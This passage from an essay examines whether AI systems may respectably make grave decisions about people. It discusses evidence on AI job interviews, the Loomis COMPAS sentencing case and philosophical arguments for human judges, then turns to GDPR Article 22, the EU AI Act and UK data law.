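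Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, surveyed people about decisions that firms had made by algorithm. Respondents saw decisions with good outcomes as more legitimate, and the chance to appeal made bad outcomes more acceptable. But neither a good outcome nor the chance to appeal made up for a decision based on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week.

People still say that they want humans involved. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers repeatedly chose between hypothetical hiring processes, some of which involved a human and some of which used AI alone. Of the 1,911 who saw both kinds, 77% leaned towards those with a human, though this figure is noisy because each person made only eight choices. Job seekers whom AI had evaluated before did not differ significantly from the rest, so there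 is no clear sign that people stop minding AI evaluation once they have experienced it.

What applicants do is another matter. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and randomly varied the next step for 3,296 applicants:

| Next step | Applicants | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
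| Live video interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Record answers to set questions, with nobody on the other end | 2,535 | 40% |

The researchers told some of the applicants who had to record their answers that AI would assess them, and told others that humans would. Completion was only about three percentage points lower among those told to expect AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Applicants minded having nobody to talk to much more than they minded being assessed by AI.

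That seems to support the relational argument, since people who record answers for a stranger to watch later have no mutual awareness with anyone, even if the stranger is human. But a separate experiment with 606 people suggests a more ordinary explanation. Participants thought a recorded interview meant more competition for the job and a less fair process. An employer has to spend time on each live interview, so an invitation to one suggests the applicant has a decent chance.

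Avery and colleagues also found that AI scores were at least twice as good as human scores at predicting how applicants were doing in the job market a year later. Human assessors' scores shifted with the time of day, and their view of an applicant's first answer affected how they scored the others. So if the dancer's fear of doing worse is a fear of inaccurate judgement, it may be out of date for job interviews.

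### Anna AI and the call centres

In 2025 software could hold a spoken conversation, so most companies did not have to use recordings for AI interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied such a system at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The experiment randomly assigned about 60% of the 67,056 eligible applicants to an AI interviewer, 20% to a human recruiter, and 20% to a group who could choose between the two.

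The AI, called Anna, interviewed applicants by phone. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered commuting, shift work, experience and career goals, and it could ask follow-up questions. It began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Applicants then took a standard test of language and reasoning. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer a job.

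| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still there a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI group received 12% more offers, and 17% more of its applicants were still in the job after a month. The recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do as well as they did or worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were slightly more likely to last the month. If recruiters had made the extra offers because they were too generous to people they had not interviewed themselves, the extra recruits should have been worse. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

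Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters. The recruiters were much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant did not meet a requirement. So the AI may have given applicants a better chance to present themselves, which is part of considering them seriously.

Applicants who answered a survey rated AI and human interviews about equally for fairness and for how much the interviewer valued their time. They found the AI less natural, but 3.3% reported gender discrimination by the AI, compared with 6.0% for human recruiters. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and the discrimination figure for recruiters rests on about 20 people. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant was unwilling to continue talking to the AI.

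Among applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% chose the AI. This is compatible with the finding that 77% of job seekers lean towards human involvement, because Anna's applicants knew that a person would decide whichever interviewer they chose.

Applicants could talk to the AI almost at once but had to wait for a recruiter, so the two options were unequal in this respect too. If applicants did not choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which they wanted. Among in-person applicants, whom a recruiter asked to choose, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of remote applicants. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* also mentions the appeal of a standardised process that seems more objective, and reports Jabarian's caution that voice AI probably suits routine, high-volume jobs best.

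### Three ways to explain the preference

Defenders of AI interviews can now argue that employers can hardly owe applicants a human interviewer if most applicants would rather not have one. This preference has at least three possible explanations, and only one supports that conclusion.

Perhaps the firm never owed applicants any recognition at this stage. Much of the interview was about whether they lived close enough and could work nights. Nobody thinks that a company wrongs people by collecting such facts on a form, and on this view Anna does the same job as a form. The comparison is weaker for the questions about career goals, because an applicant who explains what she hopes to do with her life may well want someone to take it in. A recruiter could still do so afterwards by listening to the recording.

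Perhaps the firm did owe applicants a human interviewer, but they waived their right to one. A patient who lets medical students watch her operation has a right to privacy and chooses not to use it. An applicant might similarly give up a conversation with a recruiter to get an interview today. But a waiver counts only if the person knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative. Many automated systems fail to meet these conditions, which makes consent a poor basis for their legitimacy. An applicant who urgently needs a wage, for example, may not feel able to wait for a recruiter.

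She may also not know that an employer could treat her choice of the AI as a sign that she is a weaker applicant, and if she doesn't know, she hasn't agreed to that use of it. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same experiment. In the model, when firms take the choice into account, weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

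The remaining possibility is that applicants expected recruiters to treat them badly. If so, their choice of the AI does not show that recruiters needn't give applicants recognition. If recruiters are hurried, interrupt people and sometimes discriminate, applicants may get very little recognition from them, and so give up very little by choosing the AI. The shorter human interviews and the reports of discrimination fit this explanation. The survey ratings fit it less well, since applicants thought the recruiters about as fair as the AI, but they may have been thinking of worse interviews elsewhere when they chose.

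Each explanation can be true of different people, and better experiments could show how common each is. The firm could start by offering both interviews at the same time of day with the same wait. If the preference for AI disappeared, it was mostly a preference for speed. Next, the firm could randomly offer some applicants a choice between the AI and an unhurried recruiter with a good record, and others a choice between the AI and an ordinary recruiter. If far fewer people chose the AI when the recruiter was good, the third explanation would be true of many applicants. The firm could also tell some applicants that software would make the final decision, to see whether they had been relying on a human to make it.

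It is harder to tell whether applicants waived a claim to a human interviewer or were never owed one. People who give something up usually think it was theirs, and resent it if someone takes it without asking. So if applicants believed they had such a claim, those whom the firm assigned to the AI should have been more resentful than those who chose it. The two groups accepted job offers at almost the same rate, 92.1% and 92.6%. These rates show no sign of resentment, but people who need a job often accept one from a company that has annoyed them. Asking both groups whether the firm should have given them a choice would be a better test.

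Even that would show only what applicants think they are owed. They could expect too much, or too little, as someone who has never had a considerate employer may. Their preference is still a good reason to let them have the AI, because it would be odd to force a human interviewer on people for the sake of their own dignity. But 78% of applicants cannot waive anything for the other 22%, and most applicants in the experiment had no choice.

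An employer can address much of this difficulty by letting applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, as long as choosing a human doesn't mean a long wait and the choice doesn't count against anyone. PSG's recruiters could not see whether a remote applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it, but when people applied in person, the recruiter who asked for their choice knew what it was.

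## Sentencing by algorithm: respect and the weight of the decision

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also driven the car during a drive-by shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. Under the plea agreement they dropped the shooting charges, though the judge could still take them into account. When sentencing Loomis, the judge also referred to a risk score from a program called COMPAS, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's ruling on his appeal, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments supervise and treat offenders.

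COMPAS combines information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview, and compares it with data about other offenders. It produces three scores from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending at all and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his behaviour under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

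Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check the score because Northpointe keeps the formula secret. He also argued that the judge should have sentenced him as an individual and not as a member of a group, and that the program should not take his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and on what conditions. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings, including one that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population.

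These limits are hard to keep apart in practice, because whether a defendant goes to prison often depends on whether he can live safely under supervision. Loomis's judge mentioned the score while ruling out probation, but later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. A human being decided how long Loomis would spend in prison. To find out whether that matters, we have to imagine a case in which no human decides the sentence.

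### A correct sentence that nobody decided

Suppose a court replaces its judges with software that decides alone. Daniel has pleaded guilty to burglary. The system sentences him to three years and explains why, and a clerk reads the sentence out to him. A panel of experienced judges would have given him the same sentence for the same reasons, and would agree with the system in every other case too.

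Susienka argues that the court still wrongs Daniel. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Judges owe justice and respect to the particular defendants in front of them, as doctors owe care to their particular patients.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, recognition respect, the kind owed to anyone as a person, requires somebody to bear its moral weight.
3. To bear the weight of a decision is to endorse it as one's own and take responsibility for it, aware of what it will mean for this person's life.
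4. An AI system cannot do this, and a clerk who only reports the system's output does not do it.
5. So nobody bears the weight of Daniel's sentence, and the court denies him respect even though the sentence is correct.

Daniel's sentence contains no mistake, so Susienka's concern differs from the "responsibility gaps" that philosophers often worry about, in which an automated system makes a mistake and it is unclear whom to blame. She also considers the reply that a system treats all defendants as equals if it treats them alike. She answers that equal treatment is not enough, because Daniel should be able to stand before a judge who sees him as an equal when he is vulnerable.

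A hospital could tell a woman by automatic text message that her husband has died. The message might be accurate and better worded than what a tired doctor would say, but most people would think the hospital owed it to her to send someone to tell her. This supports part of Susienka's view, that a person should communicate a grave decision, but it doesn't show that a person should make the decision. A judge could deliver the system's sentence to Daniel with great care, just as a doctor delivers news of a death she did not choose.

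The argument depends on what it takes to bear the weight of a decision, and Susienka includes both responsibility and feeling. She writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". But a judge who feels very little, yet works through each case, reaches her own view and will explain it to anyone who asks, treats defendants with more respect than one who loses sleep over every sentence but lets his assistant choose it. Responsibility therefore seems to matter more than feeling.

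People could keep responsibility, however, even if software did much of the work. A judge could check the system's proposed sentence against the file, hear what Daniel has to say, and adopt the sentence as her own because she agrees with it. Susienka doubts that many judges would go to this trouble under pressure to conform, and a judge who signs whatever the system proposes takes no more responsibility than the clerk. That is a good reason to distrust such arrangements, but it doesn't rule out a judge relying on software and still taking responsibility.

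### Machines as moral agents, and judges in a hurry

Susienka accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. She cites the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who hold that moral judgement requires capacities machines cannot have even in principle, such as moral imagination, moral experience, or the ability to test principles against particular cases.

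Current language models test principles against cases quite well, judging by what they write, and can describe in detail what a prison sentence would do to a defendant's children. If they lack something that moral judgement needs, it is probably experience. Nobody knows whether they have experiences, so the claim that AI cannot bear the weight of a decision is only as certain as the claim that a machine is not aware of anyone.

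Susienka's fallback argument is that even a system capable of responsibility would lack the obligations humans have to one another through their relationships. But a judge has usually never met the defendant before the case. She owes him a fair hearing because the state appointed her to give him one. If a machine could take responsibility, it is hard to see why an appointment could not give it the same duties.

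Human judges may also fail to bear the weight of the decision. A judge with forty cases to finish before lunch might sentence Daniel in four minutes without looking up from the file. Susienka can say that this judge wrongs Daniel too, just as defenders of human marking have to criticise teachers who grade essays without reading them. Still, unlike software, the judge has a duty that he is failing to perform, and Daniel's lawyer can ask him to perform it. But a court that gives its judges only four minutes for each case has more or less arranged for them to fail. Daniel would lose little if that court used software instead, far less than if software replaced patient judges.

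### The people who hand over the decision

Susienka also argues that people lower their own dignity when they hand over grave decisions. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her has to consider whether the law is right. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement about what the law requires is also "a question about whether it should be followed". If software applies the law, fewer people have to face that question.

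The American philosopher John Dewey thought that democracies begin to fail when citizens stop feeling "effective responsibility" for their society. Building on this, Susienka argues that people who hand over such decisions treat themselves as having nothing of value to contribute and let their decision-making abilities decline.

The decline in ability is a plausible prediction about results. It also exposes a problem with the imaginary court, because a system can agree with expert judges only while there are expert judges. If courts stopped employing them, in forty years nobody would have the experience to say whether three years was still the right sentence for Daniel's kind of burglary.

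The claim about dignity is less convincing as a general rule. A judge who notices that she sentences more harshly late in the afternoon, and asks a program to check her decisions, is taking her responsibility seriously. People more clearly lower themselves when they hand over a decision to avoid facing it. An official who knows a policy is cruel, and is relieved that the computer will now apply it, has given up something he ought to have kept, even if the computer applies the policy exactly as he would have.

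### A judge who could be the defendant

Another argument for human judges starts from the fact that judges are themselves subject to the law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the argument that humans catch machines' errors to "wear thin" as the technology improves, so they base their case on democratic equality instead. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should also be subject to the effects of such decisions, so that the two sides could always, in some meaningful sense, change places. They call this *role-reversibility*.

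Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a stranger of dangerous driving also drives, is subject to the same law, and could be a defendant next year. She can think, "There but for the grace of God go I." They think this is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim it is why juries came into existence. Software cannot be a defendant, and they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

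Role-reversibility requires shared vulnerability, whereas joint attention requires shared awareness, and each can occur without the other. An appeal judge who decides a case from the papers, in another city, never attends to anything jointly with the defendant, but the same law binds them both. A king who is above the law might look the defendant in the eye and go through the evidence with him. They would attend to it jointly, but the king could never be in the defendant's place.

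This gives the argument an advantage over those that depend on what machines are aware of, because critics can object to a sentencing system without first settling whether machines have experiences. Even if such a system turned out to be conscious, it would not be role-reversible unless courts could try it and a punishment could be bad for it.

But it is hard to say what "could change places" means. A sixty-year-old judge can no longer be a defendant in a youth court, and a wealthy judge is very unlikely to steal food out of hunger. Many human judges therefore fail the test if it requires that they could really find themselves in the defendant's situation. If it requires only that the same laws apply to them, most judges pass, but so do the citizens who vote to introduce sentencing software, because the software might one day sentence them.

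Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. It could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges. One such end might be to stop people from imposing burdens they will never have to bear. A human judge who was above the law might sentence others carelessly. Software without interests of its own has nothing to gain from carelessness, but the people who build and buy it do, so it would be more important that those people could end up as defendants.

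In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They draw on a tradition that includes Aristotle and Seneca.

A system that always agreed with expert judges would give shorter sentences whenever they did. Suppose four years would have been a just sentence for Daniel, but a judge would have given him three out of mercy. The system also gives him three, so he spends the same time in prison, but it is doubtful that he has received mercy. When a car park barrier sticks open, drivers leave without paying, but nobody has forgiven them the charge. If mercy means that somebody who could justly have punished you more decides not to, Daniel has received the shorter sentence without receiving mercy.

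That may be a real loss, but it is an awkward basis for a complaint, because mercy goes beyond what the law owes a person and a defendant who does not get it has not been wronged. The argument is a reason for a society to want merciful judges, but it does not show that Daniel is entitled to one.

### Looking up from the file

Neither Susienka nor the role-reversibility argument explains in much detail what happens when a judge meets a defendant. Van Grunsven (2026) offers a possible mechanism in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*. People constantly see one another as beings with minds and lives that matter, usually without effort. A parent who feels a child shiver reaches for a blanket without working anything out. People also fail at this, especially with those who are unlike them, but they can get better at it. The idea of learning to see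 someone justly comes from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch.

The law sorts people into general categories, such as "repeat offender", and a file presents a defendant mainly through them. When the judge meets him, he affects her, and she begins to notice what the category leaves out. She may then set the category aside for a while and respond to the man himself. The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar, whom van Grunsven cites, thinks that looking a citizen in the eye can have this effect, and that officials who never meet the people they decide about can become detached from their suffering. On this account, software cannot perceive a defendant in this way because nothing about him can affect it.

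This is close to joint attention, but it is largely an argument about results, since the meeting is supposed to make the judge's decision fit the defendant better. If we suppose that the system always agrees with expert judges, that benefit disappears. The only remaining benefit is that somebody saw Daniel for who he was, which matters only if being seen is valuable even when it changes nothing.

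van Grunsven also admits that judges often see badly. Other people have long misread the faces and movements of autistic people, for instance. In the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act came into force, 92% of court cases went in favour of employers. Meeting the judge probably helps most those defendants whose expressions judges find easy to read. An autistic man who is sorry for what he did but avoids eye contact may strike the judge as indifferent, and he might do better with one who had read only his file. Van Grunsven tentatively suggests that software could help here by pointing out where judges' decisions show signs of such failures.

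Meeting the defendant also achieves little if the judge is not free to respond. In the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, Congress took away much of American federal judges' discretion, partly because their sentences varied so much. The resulting grid was so mechanical that officials wrote a computer program to apply it. A judge working with such a grid could meet Daniel, understand him perfectly, and still have to impose the sentence it set.

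### People like you

Susienka also objects that statistical systems judge people by what others have done. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, "not a report about people like me". Loomis made the same complaint about COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin partly accepted it. The court warned that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual, and held that relying on a score as the deciding factor would call into question whether a defendant had received an individual sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if he has never been violent.

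Human judges generalise too. The judge in Loomis's case concluded from his record that he was likely to offend again, which makes sense only because people with such records often do. Susienka goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A patient who learns that an operation succeeds for nine in ten people like her has learned something that should affect what she does.

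COMPAS generalises more crudely than a good judge does, since it uses only a limited set of facts. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases, because the assessment misses relevant circumstances. But a language model doesn't share this limit. It can read the whole file, including a letter from the defendant's employer and his own account of why he committed the offence, and can identify him as an exception.

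The complaint is stronger when it objects to lengthening anyone's sentence because of group data. Sentences are meant to punish people for what they have done, as well as to prevent further crimes, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin pointed out that predictions of reoffending are a poor guide to how severe a sentence should be. If Daniel deserves three years for his burglary, the later behaviour of other burglars cannot make him deserve four. This objection does not depend on results, but it applies equally to a judge who does the same thing in her head, and it does not rule out using software to assess how serious Daniel's burglary was.

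### Respect without a relationship

In Loomis's case, a judge did bear the weight of the decision, so if the court still treated him wrongly, Susienka's argument does not fully explain why. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, think Loomis was wronged even though he may not have been harmed, since he would have received the same sentence anyway. Racial bias does not seem to explain the wrong either, because COMPAS appears to disadvantage black defendants and Loomis is white. They explain it through autonomy, a person's ability to live by his own values and to understand his own life.

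They argue that respect for autonomy rules out subjecting people to systems they could not reasonably endorse. Whether people could endorse a system depends partly on how reliable it is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, and how much is at stake. Researchers connected with Northpointe found that COMPAS was right in about 68% of cases. Its questionnaire asks whether the defendant's parents separated, how old he was at the time, and whether a parent or sibling was ever arrested, none of which he controls. A defendant might accept such a tool for choosing a drug treatment programme, where a mistake would do him little harm, but reasonably object to its use in deciding whether he goes to prison.

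Respect for autonomy also requires letting people know where they stand. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought Loomis had enough information because he could check the 21 answers listed in his report, such as how many times he had been arrested. Rubel and colleagues reply that he could not find out how the program turned those answers into a score, or whether it had done so correctly. He needed to know this to decide, for example, whether to appeal. But they think he had a claim to know even if he could do nothing with the information, because going to prison is among the most important things that can happen to anyone, and a person should be able to understand why it is happening to him.

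Their other cases come from schools. Tennessee based part of its evaluations of an art teacher and a physical education teacher on schoolwide test results in subjects they did not teach. When those results fell, one lost a bonus and the other lost the chance to be considered for tenure, though observers still rated their lessons as excellent. Houston's school district used a secret formula to identify ineffective teachers, and refused to correct mistakes in one teacher's score because recalculating it could change everybody else's.

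These complaints do not depend on a relationship between the decider and the person judged. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that committees and bureaucracies can wrong people in the same ways, though they think the danger is greater with algorithms because people put too much trust in mathematics and companies can keep their formulas secret. They also describe "agency laundering", in which someone passes off a decision as the work of a neutral process. An owner who wants to get rid of older, better-paid staff might hire a consultant who she knows will recommend it, then point to the report. A court could use a risk score in this way. They do not think Loomis's court did, since the judge gave other reasons, and the rule requiring judges to give such reasons makes it harder for other courts to do it.

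This account fits *Loomis* better than Susienka's does, and officials can use it to identify what to fix. For the same reason, it offers far fewer grounds for objecting to Daniel's sentence. The system used to sentence him is reliable, explains its decisions, and can judge him only on what he did. If Daniel could reasonably endorse it, the court has respected his autonomy. Susienka would say that he could not, because nobody bears the weight of the decision. The disagreement is then about whether it is reasonable to insist on a human judge, and the idea of reasonable endorsement cannot settle that by itself.

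### How much accuracy is respect worth?

People may well consider human judges fairer than AI judges, but possibly for different reasons. Some may expect a human to be more accurate and thorough, and they should mind AI judges less as software improves. Others may want a judge who can understand their point of view. Only the second reason would do much to support Susienka's view, since she expects defendants to have a grievance even when the machine is accurate.

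People seemed to object to hiring algorithms more because they doubted their accuracy than because they found them disrespectful, and the same may be true of algorithms in court. But survey respondents who imagine a court case are not facing prison. A real defendant may care more than they do about being understood, or may care only about the length of the sentence.

Human judges and sentencing software would not give identical sentences in practice, so a court might have to choose between respect and accuracy. Suppose a district's judges sentence 1,000 people a year and give 100 of them a year too long, while software would make that mistake with only 40. Replacing the judges would spare 60 people an extra year in prison, but all 1,000 would lose a human judge. Averaged over all the defendants, the 60 years saved come to about 22 days each. So if we simply add up gains and losses, the judges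 are worth keeping only if the average defendant would be willing to serve about 22 more days to have a person decide.

Some defendants might accept that, but averages understate the complaint of the 60 who would serve the extra year. They could say that the court was keeping them in prison longer to protect everyone else's dignity. Human sentencing can also fail to respect defendants. A judge who gives a man an extra year because of his race fails to treat him as an equal, and that failure is much worse than a machine's inability to recognise anyone. Susienka thinks societies should try to correct their judges' faults instead of giving up on human judges. That is reasonable advice for a legislature, but it does not help a man whose case comes up next week.

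The figures in the example also depend on someone being able to tell when a sentence is a year too long. Researchers can check a prediction of reoffending, at least for people the courts release, by seeing who is arrested again. But no later event can show whether Daniel deserved three years. The best available standard is what judges would say after careful thought, and they disagree. The case for putting accuracy first is therefore strongest for predictions, where researchers can show that a program is more accurate than a judge, and weakest for deciding how much punishment someone deserves.

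Courts could let defendants choose between a human and an AI judge, as some employers let applicants choose an interviewer. Susienka does not want to prevent people from choosing an AI judge. But most defendants would presumably pick the judge they expected to be more lenient, so their choices would reveal little about how they valued respect. Judges also have duties to victims. The woman whose house Daniel burgled may want somebody to hear what it was like to come home and find the door open, and Daniel cannot give up her claim to a human judge when he gives up his own.

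## The legal right to a human decision

Since May 2018, people in the European Union have had a right not to be subject to some decisions made by software alone. This right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations. The two leading cases about Article 22 concern a loan and a phone contract.

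A right to a human decision could protect people by having a human correct the software's mistakes, or listen to their objections and give them reasons. It could also protect a claim to recognition from whoever judges them, which people might have even if the software made no mistakes and its decisions came with perfect explanations. If lawmakers wanted only correct decisions and a fair hearing, better software could one day make the right unnecessary.

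### Article 22 clause by clause

The opening clause covers any decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement.

The word "solely" is hard to interpret. Huq (2020) explains in *A Right to a Human Decision* that official EU guidance treats a decision as outside the clause if a person reviews it in a "meaningful" way and takes other factors into account. But the GDPR does not specify whether the reviewer must reconsider the whole case or only check that the system followed the correct procedure.

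The next clause allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The last clause mainly protects privacy and prevents discrimination by restricting the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

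The exception for contracts fits badly with a claim to recognition, because it applies whether or not the person minds. If applicants had a claim to be judged by someone who could relate to them, it would be odd for them to lose it by applying for a phone contract. The exception for consent makes more sense, since people can waive a claim.

### Two refusals of credit

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked the company to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.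 SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

OQ was refused a loan by a lender that did not know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but had not made the decision. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Banks did so here, refusing a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR bans such decisions even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The German court that had referred the case seriously doubted that German law provided one.

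Under this ruling, Article 22 still covers a score when a bank employee signs the decision, if the bank nearly always follows the score. But the CJEU's reasons concern errors, discrimination and access to information, and none of them depends on whether anyone at the bank was aware of OQ as a person.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, as the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. The full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, adds that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had found the opposite.

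The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the firm had used her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she needed something short and clear. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

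According to the judgment, the main purpose of such an explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. An automatic letter could serve that purpose by telling the customer, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. So the ruling protects her ability to find mistakes and challenge them, but does not require anyone to relate to her.

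### The AI Act and the British alternative

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that decide student admissions, evaluate students' learning, detect cheating in exams, screen job applicants or help judges apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

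Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer could do that by monitoring an essay-marking system's statistics without reading any essays. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. As in the Austrian case, software could write the explanation.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to schools and employers depends on the current text.

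The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Most of the Act's remaining data protection rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the UK data protection regulator's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (ICO, 2026). *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the new approach as permission with safeguards.

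The amended law, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Ministers can define this phrase further, with Parliament's approval. Organisations no longer need one of the three EU exceptions to automate most decisions with significant effects, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. They must still tell people about automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

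A British employer can therefore let software reject an applicant and involve a person only if the applicant asks. She loses little if the safeguards work and all that matters is correcting mistakes and hearing objections. But if she has a claim to be judged by a person, the law now makes her ask for a human decision after software has already rejected her. The EU's exception for contracts can have the same effect.

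| Rule | Helps correct errors? | Helps people be heard and get reasons? | Protects recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but the exceptions fit badly |
| Human intervention, in the EU and UK | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Right to state a view and contest the decision | Yes | Yes | Only if being heard takes a human listener |
| Right to an explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
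| Human oversight under the AI Act | Yes | Not directly | No |

### Why does the reviewer have to be human?

The right to human intervention is the best place to look for a legal claim to recognition. Suppose a lender replaces its human reviewers with a second program that considers objections, finds mistakes and explains its conclusions as well as the best human reviewer. If the lender relies on a contract or on consent, it would still break Article 22. Someone who supports the right only because people catch errors and listen to objections would have no reason to keep the requirement for a human. Anyone who would keep it needs another reason, which could be recognition or a person's ability to take responsibility for the decision. Until such a program exists, the requirement makes sense without either reason.

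Being heard may itself require a person. Huq remarks that a hearing is hard to make sense of without someone who is present or reads what people submit. But "being heard" can mean either that what you say affects the decision or that somebody takes it in. OQ wanted SCHUFA to erase incorrect data, and a program could do that. A widow who missed some payments while her husband was dying may also want a person to understand why.

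The history of the right gives little guidance on its purpose. Huq traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on automatic processing that described their profile or personality. This law comes closer to the relational argument than Article 22 does, because it made no exception for accurate profiles, but legislators may have doubted that a profile could ever be accurate enough. An EU directive of 1995 introduced a forerunner of Article 22, and Huq found little evidence of what it was meant to achieve. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave suggests that lawmakers feared automation would reduce people's role in important decisions. Huq replies that this restates the rule without explaining why people should have that role.

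Others appeal to dignity. Jones's *The right to a human in the loop* (2017) explores its role in European law on automated decisions, and Thomas Helbing's guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the right as protection against becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". But someone who can find out why software refused her, argue against the refusal and get it changed is hardly a mere object. To argue from dignity to recognition, a defender of the right would have to show that she still lacks something.

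The AI Act's preamble comes closest to requiring a human decision for its own sake. It states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must still make the final decision. Even this requirement could rest on concern for accuracy or judicial independence.

### Huq's case against the right

Huq argues against a right to a human decision, although Susienka, who argues for a moral right to one in some high-stakes cases, lists him as another advocate. Huq focuses on governments that use software to allocate benefits or coerce people. People design such software and choose its training data, so every machine decision involves humans at some stage. He concludes that a right to a human decision must mean a right to have someone consider the case after the software has classified the person.

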